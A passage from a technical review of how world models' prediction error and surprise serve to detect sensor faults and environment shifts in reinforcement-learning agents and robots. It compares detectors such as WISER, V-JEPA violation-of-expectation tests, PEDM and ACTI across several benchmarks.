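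For seven sensors this takes at most 14 passes through the encoder, compared with 128 to try every combination. The shortcut usually performed about as well as the full search. A missing sensor would itself raise an ordinary world model's surprise, so during training the program blanks out random sensors at each step.

The tests used DreamerV3 agents in CARLA and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. The researchers corrupted some of the sensors with random noise, glare, jitter, blocked regions or delay, but always left at least one intact. In CARLA's three driving tasks, an ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below as up to five sensors failed, while WISER's declined only mildly. WISER also did better than an agent trained with missing sensors but with no way to choose between them, which suggests the selection itself helps. On random noise,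 it matched an agent trained on that noise. Delayed images reduced every agent's score.

With one sensor, the agent has nothing to switch to except its own predictions. WISER then handles each image in three stages:

1. The world model encodes and redraws the image with an empty history. If the average difference between image and drawing is below a threshold, the agent accepts the image.
2. Otherwise, the model redraws the image with the real history, which may remove light noise. If the result passes the same test, the agent uses it in place of the original.
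3. If it fails, the agent rejects the image and continues from the latent state that the model predicted.

When the agent accepts an image after rejecting earlier ones, it resets its latent state to match that image, because the predicted states may have drifted. The threshold of five standard deviations allows less than one false rejection in a million images if the normal scores are Gaussian. For other distributions, the rate could be as high as 3.8%, so the rate needs checking on normal data.

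In CARLA's four-lane task, this method outscored an ordinary agent, a simple image filter and a world model designed to resist noise under every type of corruption. The share of corrupted images mattered more than the strength of the corruption. This may be because a larger share makes the agent rely on its own predictions for longer.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried replacing the redrawing test with either KL surprise or an image classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without random noise. The table shows the average driving score when 75% or 87.5% of the images were corrupted.

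| Corruption | KL surprise, 75% | Classifier, 75% | KL surprise, 87.5% | Classifier, 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 242 | 572 | 164 | 391 |
| Blocked regions | 276 | 484 | 258 | 229 |
| Colour fringes | 106 | −188 | −18 | −439 |
| Jitter | 72 | −466 | 39 | −1,237 |
| Glare | 100 | −578 | 55 | −717 |

The classifier did better on the noise it was trained on but failed badly on colour fringes, jitter and glare. KL surprise avoided such failures and did not need the noise to be specified in advance. However, its scores were modest, and in most cases their standard deviation was larger than their mean.

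A further experiment used Cosmos Predict 2.5, a diffusion model that generates video. The researchers corrupted 75% of an input video of a robot arm pouring a drink, and rejected frames that differed too much from the model's prediction. A standard quality score for the generated video rose from 0.755 to 0.810, or about 7%. The gain was largest for jitter, at 0.093, and smallest for blocked regions, at 0.023. The score measures the video's visual quality and consistency, so the result doesn't show that a robot would act better.

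### When the surprising reading is correct

A surprising reading can come from a broken sensor or from a real change in the world, and WISER treats both as faults. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. The front camera's reading gives a KL surprise of 5 nats, while a map view that shows only the planned route gives 0.1 nats. Choosing the reading with the lowest surprise means dropping the camera and driving on. The rule favours uninformative sensors in general, because a reading that adds nothing to the prediction leaves the posterior close to the prior.

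As with the encoder that ignores smoke, the mistake can sustain itself. The next prediction is still based on how the world was before it changed, so the next accurate reading is surprising too.

The one-sensor method for DreamerV3 is less exposed to this danger. Its test uses an empty history, so it rejects strange-looking images rather than unexpected events. An image of a jammed door would pass because a shut door looks familiar. The test might reject an image of an unfamiliar animal on the road, although a small animal changes the average pixel difference very little. The Cosmos version compares each frame with a prediction from the previous frame, so it could reject a correct image of a glass that suddenly tips over.

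Zollicoffer and colleagues study what they call a "focused subset of novelty adaptation", in which transitions become noisy. The driving tests corrupted sensors and left the world unchanged. A small additional experiment in the survival game Crafter altered the game itself, for example by making some harmless cows attack the player. Discarding surprising views of the game improved the agent's score there too, but the researchers treat this as outside their main scope and claim only "some potential".

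Comparing sensors could help distinguish a sensor fault from a real change in the environment. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each fail independently in 1% of situations, and an obstacle appears in another 1%. If both readings become surprising at once, an obstacle is about 100 times as likely as a double fault. WISER doesn't use this evidence, and would discard both readings if a third sensor that can't detect the obstacle matched the prediction. The designer can, however, list sensors that the agent must never drop. Zollicoffer and colleagues also suggest that an agent relying on its predictions could act cautiously, for example by pulling over, which limits the harm if the rejected reading was correct.

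## Which shifts surprise registers and which it misses

A surprise detector works only if its score rises for the changes that matter and stays low for ordinary events. The most favourable evidence for prediction error comes from the violation-of-expectation test, which researchers borrowed from developmental psychology. In the original test, an infant watches two nearly identical scenes, one of which is physically impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. If the infant looks longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that the infant expected something else. When researchers test a world model, they measure prediction error instead of looking time.

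### Impossible events on video

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA learns from ordinary videos by predicting the features of regions that the training program has hidden. It receives no actions, so it predicts only as an onlooker. The test scores each video in four steps:

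1. The encoder processes the first few frames of a short window, usually 16 frames long. These frames are the context.
2. From the context, the predictor computes the features of the remaining frames.
3. The surprise is the total absolute difference between the predicted features and those of the real frames.
4. The window moves forward by two frames, and the steps repeat until the end of the video.

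In each pair, the video with the higher average surprise counts as the impossible one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, which both use simulated videos, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. A similar model that predicts pixels and two large language models that accept video did hardly better than untrained networks.

Results differ widely between physical rules, which the overall figures don't show. The table compares the average accuracy of five smaller V-JEPA models with that of 20 untrained networks.

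| Rule that the video breaks | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects don't vanish | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Objects need support to stay up | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Objects don't change course by themselves | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

On GRASP, V-JEPA had no significant advantage for colour changes, collisions or solidity (the rule that objects can't pass through each other). Garrido and colleagues suspect that objects interact too rarely in the training videos and that the model's low frame rate makes contact hard to predict.

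These accuracies overstate how well the score would work as an alarm. Garrido and colleagues chose the context length that gave the best accuracy for each rule, although using a single length lowered V-JEPA's accuracy only a little. The pairing helps more, because both videos show the same objects against the same background and the difficulty of the scene cancels out. A robot's camera records only one video, with no matching, physically possible video to compare it with.

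Garrido and colleagues also scored the IntPhys videos individually. For vanishing objects, the average surprise was about 0.57 in impossible videos and 0.56 in possible ones, with standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.016. If the scores follow normal distributions, the test statistics correspond to an AUROC of about 0.66. Using each video's highest surprise instead of its average raises the AUROC to about 0.86, because a brief violation is no longer averaged with the rest of the video.

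Even when a model correctly picks the impossible video in a pair, its choice may have little to do with the violation. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plotted surprise frame by frame for several V-JEPA models. The curves for the possible and impossible videos had nearly the same shape, in a pair that every model classified correctly and in one that every model got wrong. The paper concludes that accuracy based on average surprise is very sensitive to noise. These plots are only qualitative evidence, but *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) raises a similar objection to scoring whole clips. It marks where and when evidence of a violation is visible and measures the error only there.

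### Teleporting objects

Maes and colleagues ran a violation-of-expectation test on LeWorldModel, which receives the agent's actions. They used three simulated tasks: moving between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) and handling a cube with a robot arm. In each task, they compared an unaltered sequence with one in which an object suddenly changed colour and one in which objects jumped to random positions.

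The jumps produced a spike in prediction error that was statistically significant in all three tasks. The colour changes produced a smaller increase that was not significant. This pattern is promising for a detector, since an object teleporting usually matters more than one changing colour.

However, a teleporting object is easy to detect. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) ran a similar test on video from outdoor robots, with artificial disruptions of motion and appearance. Both of its models classified the clips too well for accuracy to separate the two models, so the paper compared the size of the gap in surprise instead. Success on abrupt jumps is therefore little evidence that a model can detect subtler changes. A non-significant result for colour also doesn't show that colour has no effect, and a later study found a substantial effect.

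### The ball that stops

Hristov and colleagues designed an experiment in which the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another. A ball falls towards a small platform that is either solid or has a gap in the middle, then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only if the platform is solid, and falling further is possible only if there is a gap.

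They rendered these four cases for 256 configurations, which differed in ball size, camera position and other details. Each had three versions: one in the original colours, one with the hue shifted throughout, and one with the hue shifted from partway through. This gave 3,072 four-second clips. The largest V-JEPA 2 model received the first second of each clip, which ends about 0.2 seconds before the ball reaches the platform, and predicted the features of the remaining three seconds.

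The error depended on the ball's path, not on whether that path was physically possible. Clips in which the ball stopped had a higher average error than clips in which it fell, by 0.0069 over the gap, where stopping is impossible, and by 0.0067 on the solid platform, where stopping is possible.

Hristov and colleagues also tested the score as an alarm. They chose the threshold with the best balanced accuracy on 24 other configurations and applied it unchanged. These are the results for the original colours:

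| Setting | Lawful event | False alarms | Missed violations | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Ball stops | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% | 0.083 |
| Gap | Ball falls | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% | 0.882 |
| Both | – | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 0.499 |

With both settings combined, the detector did little better than guessing, although it would look useful if tested only over the gap. On the solid platform, every lawful clip set off the alarm, and the AUROC was 0.083, which means the score ranked the clips in almost exactly the wrong order. A different threshold would probably not have helped much, since this one was already the best for the calibration clips. Shifting the hue lowered the combined accuracy only slightly, to 52.4% when the shift covered the whole clip and 51.5% when it was sudden.

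In each setting, the stopping and falling clips share the same first second, so the model's prediction is identical for both. The prediction must therefore have been closer to the features of the falling ball, even with a solid platform in view. The model may extend the fall without accounting for the platform, which would fit V-JEPA's weak results on solidity. Alternatively, motionless scenes may give this type of model a higher error in general.

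### Still frames, colours and wrong actions

Another experiment by Hristov and colleagues supports the second possibility. They divided 192 simulated videos of colliding objects, falling dominoes and objects pushed by water into 16-frame windows, then made frozen versions of each window by replacing every frame with a copy of its first, middle or last frame. A smaller V-JEPA 2 model had a higher average error on the frozen versions than on the originals. In about 84% of windows, its error on the real motion was no higher than its average error on the frozen versions.

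A frozen picture can be a camera fault, so a high error there isn't always a false alarm. But the result means that the score can be high when no event has occurred. In this experiment, the encoder processed all 16 frames together before the program separated the context from the frames to predict, so information about the outcome could have leaked into the prediction.

With the same model, shifting the hue of a whole window of frames or darkening all of it lowered the error slightly, so a lasting change of appearance can make a scene score as more normal. When Hristov and colleagues changed only the last four frames, which the model had to predict, the average effect was too uncertain to tell whether the error rose or fell.

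They also tested LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which all receive actions. JEPA-WM uses the same frozen image encoder as DINO-WM but a different predictor. For the same real outcome, the researchers gave each model either the action that had caused it or the reverse of that action. The reversed action raised the average error in all three models, so their predictions do depend on the action. The size of the increase varied enormously, as these results from PushT show:

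| Model | Error with correct action | Error with reversed action | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.0084 | 0.2535 | about 30-fold |
| DINO-WM | 0.2186 | 0.2216 | 1.4% |
| JEPA-WM | 0.3360 | 0.3388 | 0.8% |

Only the relative increases are comparable across models. A robot that moves the wrong way should be easy to detect with LeWorldModel. It would be hard to distinguish from ordinary motion with DINO-WM, because the error already rises from 0.062 to 0.219 when a still scene is replaced with one that moves as commanded. This may be because DINO-WM averages its score over patches covering the whole image, while the action moves only a small part of it.

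Shifting the hue affected the error more than reversing the action did in all three models. Hristov and colleagues chose hue shifts that altered the image about as much as the actions did. In DINO-WM, the hue shift raised the error by 0.050 and the reversed action raised it by 0.003, each compared with its own normal case.

The choice of colour also matters. In PushT, the agent is a blue disc and the block is grey. Painting the block in the agent's blue gave LeWorldModel a higher error than painting it orange in 233 of 256 episodes, although both changed the image equally. This may partly explain why these results differ from the weak colour effect that Maes and colleagues found, since a result with one colour may not hold for another.

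### Impossibility and mismatch

The falling-ball experiment shows that a high prediction error does not by itself mean that something physically impossible has happened. This is true even when the model holds some information about physics. A simple classifier using V-JEPA 2's features could tell possible events from impossible ones with 58% accuracy in *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder successor to IntPhys. A classifier identifying which of four colour and brightness treatments a clip had received reached 98%. In the encoder's final layer, a strong hue shift moved the features about four times as far as the change from a possible to an impossible event did.

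The experiment is still consistent with a weaker claim, that a high error indicates a mismatch between the model's prediction and the encoded outcome. The lawful stop on the platform was such a mismatch, because the model's prediction was wrong. An out-of-distribution detector needs only this weaker claim, plus evidence that its model predicts normal events well. V-JEPA 2 learned from general video, not from these rendered platforms. An agent's own world model, trained on thousands of balls landing on solid platforms, should make smaller errors on such landings, although nobody has repeated the experiment with such a model. Hristov and colleagues used one family of scenes with few cameras and colours, and do not claim to have found a general limit on anomaly detection.

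### When surprise stays low

The world can also change without producing a mismatch between prediction and outcome. In the earlier smoke example, this happened because the encoder's output followed the prior. It can also happen because the encoder replaces an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one, which Hansen and Wang (2026) call "perceptual hallucination" in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. In their example, the model receives an image of a maze that was absent from training. Its decoder redraws the image with the agent and the goal in the right places, but with the walls of a maze from the training data.

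If the predictor and the encoder both represent the old maze, latent prediction error or KL surprise may stay low. The score would rise only when the agent's movements conflict with the old walls, for example when it walks through a passage that the old maze didn't have. Posterior collapse also keeps the score low, but it does so everywhere, whereas this kind of perceptual hallucination can occur in a model that works well on familiar scenes.

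Hansen and Wang measured how large the problem can be by training a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated tasks and holding out ten others. The model follows the design of Dreamer 4, in which a transformer predicts the codes of a separately trained encoder. The reconstructed images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 38.3 decibels on familiar tasks and 17.3 on unseen ones, which corresponds to a squared pixel error about 120 times as large on the unseen tasks. Four publicly available encoders trained on far broader data showed almost no such gap.

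The encoder was also the main obstacle to learning the new tasks. Hansen and Wang collected 50 sequences per task with random actions. When they retrained only the transformer, its rollouts were 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. When they retrained the encoder and decoder too, the rollouts were 2.7 decibels better than that baseline. These experiments measured image quality, not how often an alarm would detect a shift, so it is still an inference that a misread scene leads to a low surprise score. They do support monitoring the reconstruction error, as suggested earlier, since it was very high on these same tasks.

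Hansen and Wang describe two further failures. One is action marginalisation, where the prediction hardly depends on the action. They test for it by shuffling actions among sequences, which raised their model's one-step error by only 12% on the ten unseen tasks. Such a model would predict almost the same outcome for a command and its reverse, so faulty action execution would cause little surprise. Hristov and colleagues' results for DINO-WM suggest that this surprise can be weak on a familiar task too.

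In scene divergence, an imagined rollout departs from what could really happen. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point. This matters most for detectors that predict many steps ahead. A detector that compares its predictions with the real outcome may produce a large error where the training data had poor coverage. One that scores only the imagined states may miss the failure, as when Berger and colleagues' rollouts drifted back to familiar regions.

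Hansen and Wang attribute all three failures mainly to gaps in the training data. Adding data from the unseen tasks helped greatly, whereas sampling the existing tasks more evenly improved rollouts by only 0.9 decibels. They also propose three warning signals that don't need the next observation. The first decodes a predicted state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how far the state has moved. The second starts the prediction from several samples of random noise and measures how much the results differ. The third measures how much a prediction keeps changing while the model refines it. Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a correlation of about 0.8 with poor rollouts. Those sequences came from the training tasks, so the correlation doesn't establish how well the signals work in a new environment.

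Surprise can also fade after a successful detection, because each new observation enters a recurrent model's history and changes the next prediction. Suppose the floor was slippery in 1% of training episodes. A robot's foot slips on 90% of steps on a slippery floor and on 5% of steps on a dry one. If the robot now slips four times in a row, a perfect model produces these scores:

| Slip | Probability of a slip before it happens | Surprisal (nats) |
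|---|---|---|
| First | 0.06 | 2.8 |
| Second | 0.18 | 1.7 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Fourth | 0.89 | 0.1 |

By the fourth slip, the model predicts more slipping from the earlier slips, so the score is close to zero even though the robot is still slipping. CUSUM would have only the first few steps to reach its threshold. A return to low scores also doesn't prove that conditions are back to normal, so an alarm should stay on until someone has checked the cause.

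It is unclear how far a real RSSM absorbs a change that never occurred in training. The lava in DoorKey seems to be surprising only when it first comes into view, which hints that the model absorbs it after that. The recolouring experiments give only indirect evidence, because their models predict from a short window of past frames. When the new colour appears in the past frames as well as the next one, the prediction can shift along with the outcome. In PushT, the difference in error between the blue and the orange block fell from 0.49 to 0.11 when the new colour was present in all four frames instead of only the last.

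A short memory causes the opposite problem, because the model can't detect a change once it has lost the information that would reveal it. *IntPhys 2* examined a scene in which a ball disappears behind a screen and should come out almost 200 frames later. V-JEPA's surprise was no higher when the ball failed to reappear than when it came out. *IntPhys 2* concludes that looking so far back is too difficult for the model. An agent that returns to a room after several minutes could likewise fail to detect that an object is gone.

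All these failures arise without anyone trying to cause them. The tests described here give no reason to trust a low score when someone has chosen the inputs to keep surprise low.

### When surprise is high in a normal world

The first steps of an episode can cause a false alarm, because an RSSM's first prior has to cover every way an episode might begin. If there are 1,000 equally likely starting layouts and the first image shows which one it is, the KL surprise is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A jammed door that the prior gave a 1% probability scores only 4.6 nats. A designer who calibrates on the highest score of each normal episode would then set the threshold above 6.9 nats, and the detector would miss the door. The designer can ignore the first few steps or give them their own threshold, but either choice makes changes present from the start harder to detect.

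Harmless changes of appearance can also raise the score, as the hue shifts in the three action-conditioned models show. When only the newest frame changes colour, the prediction stays the same and the whole increase comes from the encoder. A lamp switching on could therefore raise the score at that moment, even if it makes no difference to the task. But whether a colour change is harmless depends on the setting. Hristov and colleagues point out that an object that suddenly changes colour may break a physical rule, and on a real robot a part that turns red could be overheating.

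Rare but normal events raise the score because the model had little chance to predict them. In the scene from *IntPhys 2*, V-JEPA's surprise rose at ordinary moments, when the ball entered the picture and began to speed up. Garrido and colleagues saw similar spikes when objects entered a scene. On IntPhys, they removed these spikes by computing the surprise with several context lengths at each starting point and keeping the lowest value. In an alarm, the same filter might also remove the spike from a brief fault. Gaps in the training data also raise the score, as in the fake-goal test of Zollicoffer and colleagues.

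Fast motion can raise the surprise score even when it is common. In a preliminary sample of ten videos, Hristov and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between prediction error and the amount of change between consecutive frames. Hansen and Wang had the same problem with their warning signals. They divided each signal by the typical change in the latent state per step, and the signals then predicted failure better. A similar correction to surprise would reduce false alarms when a robot runs. But if the divisor followed the current motion too closely, a sudden fall would raise both the error and the divisor, which could suppress the alarm.

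## The detectors compared on the same data

Most of the results so far come from studies that tested one new detector against a few others, and each study used its own tasks and thresholds. To compare the families of detectors properly, several detectors have to score the same faults in the same runs.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) made an early comparison of detectors in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They changed physical parameters in tasks without images and corrupted observations in tasks with images, and found that ensembles did best. Nasvytis and colleagues added time-correlated disturbances and a detector called DEXTER, which computes many summary statistics of each state variable's recent values and passes them to an isolation forest. The forest scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the rest of the data.

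### Nine faults in one lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, compares eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with four engine commands. The state consists of eight numbers for position, velocity, tilt, spin and leg contact. The same trained agent flew every episode. The detectors trained on 30 normal episodes and were tested on 20 episodes per fault, each up to 500 steps long. Every fault began at step 166 and lasted until the episode ended.

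Five of the faults alter the recorded observations after the flight. They add sensor noise, set random readings to zero (dropout), shuffle a variable's values over time (correlation break), shift and widen all the readings (regime switch), or delay the observations. Because the agent received clean readings during the flight, these tests don't include its reaction to a faulty sensor.

The other four faults act during the flight. A stuck actuator repeats an old engine command. Dynamics scaling multiplies every change of state by a constant, and gradual drift raises that constant over 200 steps. Action-conditioned dynamics applies the constant only when the agent commands the main engine.

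Earlier sections described six of the detectors. Of the other two, the time-series detector summarises a rolling window of recent values, and the Lyapunov detector measures how quickly a trajectory moves away from its nearest neighbour in the normal data. The table gives averages over the nine faults.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
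| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

The false-alarm column gives the share of normal steps that exceed a threshold low enough to flag 95% of the faulty steps. A detector no better than chance would score about 95%. The delay uses each detector's own calibrated threshold. A detector that never fires counts as 334 steps late, the number of steps left in the episode.

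PEDM has the best AUROC and the worst delay. Its threshold is the largest error on held-out normal data, so many faulty steps score higher than normal ones without reaching it. The results for single faults show how much the choice of detector depends on what goes wrong:

| Fault | Best AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay of that detector | Shortest delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
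| Sensor noise | Time-series, 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | Time-series, 0.998 | 0.0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correlation break | Time-series, 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | Kernel density, 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density, 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 | 32.1 (Mahalanobis) |
| Dynamics scaling | PEDM, 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 | 26.9 (time-series) |
| Gradual drift | PEDM, 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 | 81.3 (time-series) |
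| Delayed observations | PEDM, 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 | 72.6 (time-series) |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM, 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 | 145.9 (CUSUM) |

Corrupted readings were easy to detect, even without a prediction model. PEDM performed best on the three faults that change the dynamics and on delayed observations. Ensemble disagreement was never the best detector, which fits the fact that it cannot compare a prediction with the outcome.

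The stuck actuator looks like an exception to this pattern, because a density score beat PEDM on a fault in the agent's own body. Mittag and colleagues explain that repeating the wrong command soon pushes the lander into unusual states, which the density score detects without identifying the actuator as the cause. PEDM receives the commanded action, not the one the engine carried out, so it too can detect the fault only through its effect on the state.

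A short detection delay can also be misleading. The time-series detector flagged delayed observations after 73 steps on average, but its AUROC for that fault was only 0.533. Its scores were barely higher than on normal flights, so many of these alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the fault.

### Why delays and altered dynamics stay hard

Delayed observations contain only normal states and normal transitions. If the delay is k steps, the only inconsistency is that the detector pairs each transition with the action from k steps later. If the agent took the same action at both times, that pairing is normal too. A detector therefore has evidence of the delay only at steps where the two actions have clearly different effects.

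A later experiment supports this explanation. A model that predicted LunarLander transitions without the action had an AUROC of 0.517 on delayed observations, while PEDM, which uses the action, reached 0.733.

Action-conditioned dynamics has a similar problem. The benchmark labels every step after the fault begins as anomalous, but the fault alters the dynamics only when the main engine fires. Suppose the engine fires on 30% of those steps, and a detector detects all of these but scores the other 70% like normal steps. Its AUROC would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 0.65. PEDM's 0.636 may therefore understate how well it detects the altered steps, which the benchmark doesn't report separately.

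The size of the change matters too. For PEDM on dynamics scaling, the AUROC rose with the constant:

| Each change of state multiplied by | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | 69.5% |
| 1.3 | 0.714 | 56.4% |
| 1.6 | 0.826 | 39.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.882 | 28.7% |
| 2.2 | 0.927 | 17.0% |

The headline figure of 0.927 is for a lander that moves more than twice as far per step as it should. A 15% change, which could plausibly come from a heavier load or a worn part, is hard to distinguish from normal flight.

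Mittag and colleagues present these rankings as a demonstration of their framework. The rankings come from one agent on one low-dimensional task. None of the eight detectors uses a latent world model, so the benchmark provides no evidence about KL surprise or the prediction error of a JEPA.

### Scores that rise without a fault

The AUROC figures above depend on which scores are compared with those after the fault. A detector's score can change over an episode even when nothing is wrong, because some phases are harder to predict. For instance, a lander behaves less predictably when it touches the ground than in free flight. The most obvious comparison, with scores from before the fault in the same episode, can therefore reflect a change of phase as well as the fault.

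Suppose a detector's score is always close to 1 in the first third of an episode and close to 2 afterwards. If a fault with no effect begins just as the first third ends, every score after it is higher than every score before it, so the before-and-after AUROC is 1 even though the detector has detected nothing.

Mittag and colleagues measured this effect by pretending that a fault began at step 166 of normal flights. The Lyapunov detector separated the steps before and after that point with an AUROC of 0.812. PEDM, ensemble disagreement, Mahalanobis distance, time-series features and CUSUM had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.68. Kernel density had an AUROC of 0.376, which means its scores tended to fall over time, so a before-and-after comparison would understate its performance.

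Matched-time scoring removes the advantage:

1. Run the agent with a fault that begins at a known step.
2. Run the same agent from the same random seed without the fault.
3. Discard the scores from before the fault in both runs.
4. Compute the AUROC between the remaining scores of the faulty run and those of the normal run.

Both sets of scores now cover the same steps, so a rise that occurs in every episode affects them equally. In the invented example, both sets are close to 2 and the AUROC is 0.5. In the benchmark, the Lyapunov detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, while PEDM's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. The tables above use matched-time figures.

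When a fault acts during the flight, the landers' physical states in the two runs also diverge. One lander may have touched down by step 300 while the other is still tumbling. Matched-time scoring counts such consequences as part of the fault. Like the paired videos in the violation-of-expectation tests, it can be used only for evaluation, because a deployed robot has no matching fault-free run for comparison.

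### Fifteen detectors in six environments

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, extends the comparison to LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated walking or running robots and a small version of Breakout. Each environment has ten separately trained agents. The team set the fault strengths by their measured effect on the trajectories before running any detector, so that the choice wouldn't favor a particular one.

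The follow-up also proposes a detector called ACTI. One network predicts the next state from the current state and action, and another predicts the current state from the next one. ACTI takes the difference between the two log-likelihoods and measures how many standard deviations it is from its normal value at that step of the episode. The final score is the average of this measure over the last 20 steps. The table shows ACTI and nine of the fourteen other detectors.

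| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay (steps) | Microseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
| Prediction error, one network | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 | 14 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 | 2.9 |
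| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 32.9% | 30.7 | 0.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 | 2.6 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 | 38 |

The plain prediction error of a single network was within 0.006 of PEDM's AUROC and took about 1/350 of the time. ACTI did better than both, but its backward prediction doesn't seem to be the reason. A version with only the forward network had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and a slightly shorter delay, and the follow-up study recommends that simpler version. The simpler version's score is essentially the surprisal of the next state, corrected for the usual level at that step and smoothed.

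Smoothing matters most for AUROC. At medium fault strength, averaging over 20 steps instead of scoring single steps raised AUROC by 0.040 but delayed detection by four more steps. This gain in AUROC is about as large as ACTI's lead over PEDM, which scores each step separately, so smoothing PEDM's scores might close much of the gap. Correcting for the step of the episode raised AUROC by only 0.009 but shortened the delay by 16 steps. Unlike matched-time scoring, this correction can run on a deployed robot, provided its episodes follow a similar schedule.

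Including the action added 0.010, though the same change had appeared to add 0.09 in a pilot with one agent and before-and-after scoring. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, also "detected" a pretended fault in normal runs. Much of the earlier literature lacks matched-time scoring and may therefore have overstated how well some detectors work.

All the detectors in the table used thresholds that normal steps exceed about 5% of the time, or around 25 steps in a 500-step episode. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of 19 steps. Delays of 11 or 12 steps are shorter, but they are weak evidence of how quickly these detectors would respond at a false-alarm rate that an operator could accept.

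The averages in the table also cover only the four faults that could be set to suitable strengths in all six environments: sensor noise, dropout, the regime switch and the stuck actuator. They therefore exclude pure changes in dynamics. Results for dynamics scaling varied across the environments where the team could test it. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.948 on Acrobot, 0.790 on LunarLander and 0.727 on Breakout, where the time-series detector reached 0.917. Delayed observations were hard to detect, with a best AUROC of 0.733 on LunarLander and 0.720 on Breakout. When only one action's effect changed on Acrobot, no detector exceeded 0.65.

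The follow-up added environments, which fixed one limit of the first benchmark, but its detectors still did not use the latent state of a learned world model. Even for Breakout, they received a fixed random projection of the screen. The experiments by Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore remain the main comparison between KL surprise and another detector family.

### Predicted uncertainty on a two-armed robot

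Studies on real robots do use latent world models, though with far fewer runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* tested one on a robot that a technician controls remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. A pretrained image encoder compresses the views from the two gripper cameras. A small world model, with about 570,000 trainable parameters, then uses recent images, joint readings and actions to predict a Gaussian distribution over the next latent features. It learned only from runs without failures.

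The study compared the model's average predicted standard deviation with its latent prediction error. The researchers smoothed each run's scores over 50 steps and took the maximum. They then set a threshold by applying conformal prediction to the maximums from seven normal runs, accepting false alarms in up to 15% of runs. They tested on seven other normal runs and nine failures, mostly dropped cables, and averaged the results over 32 ways of dividing the normal runs.

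| Score | Normal runs passed | Failures caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Density from a normalising flow | 86.8% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| Latent prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Distance to the nearest normal state | 80.7% | 55.2% | 66.4% |
| Autoencoder error | 80.6% | 45.8% | 61.0% |
| Clustering | 66.9% | 34.4% | 48.6% |
| Smoothness of movement | 64.7% | 25.3% | 42.6% |
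| Random scores | 55.3% | 25.7% | 38.7% |

In the paper's results, the prediction error performs worse than the flow, although the paper claims that both of its scores beat the competing methods. None of the top three is clearly ahead. With nine failures, one run accounts for 11 percentage points, so the gap between predicted uncertainty and the flow is about a third of a run. The flow, however, needs roughly 20 times as many trainable parameters.

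The researchers suggest that predicted uncertainty did better because an unfamiliar input can produce a small prediction error by chance. This may be true here, but predicted uncertainty, like ensemble disagreement, is limited because it doesn't use the outcome. In a separate simulation, the uncertainty rose when the researchers reduced the friction of a block that an agent pushes. The model receives a window of past states and actions, so it could respond once the block had begun to slide too far.

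### Foresight and labelled failures

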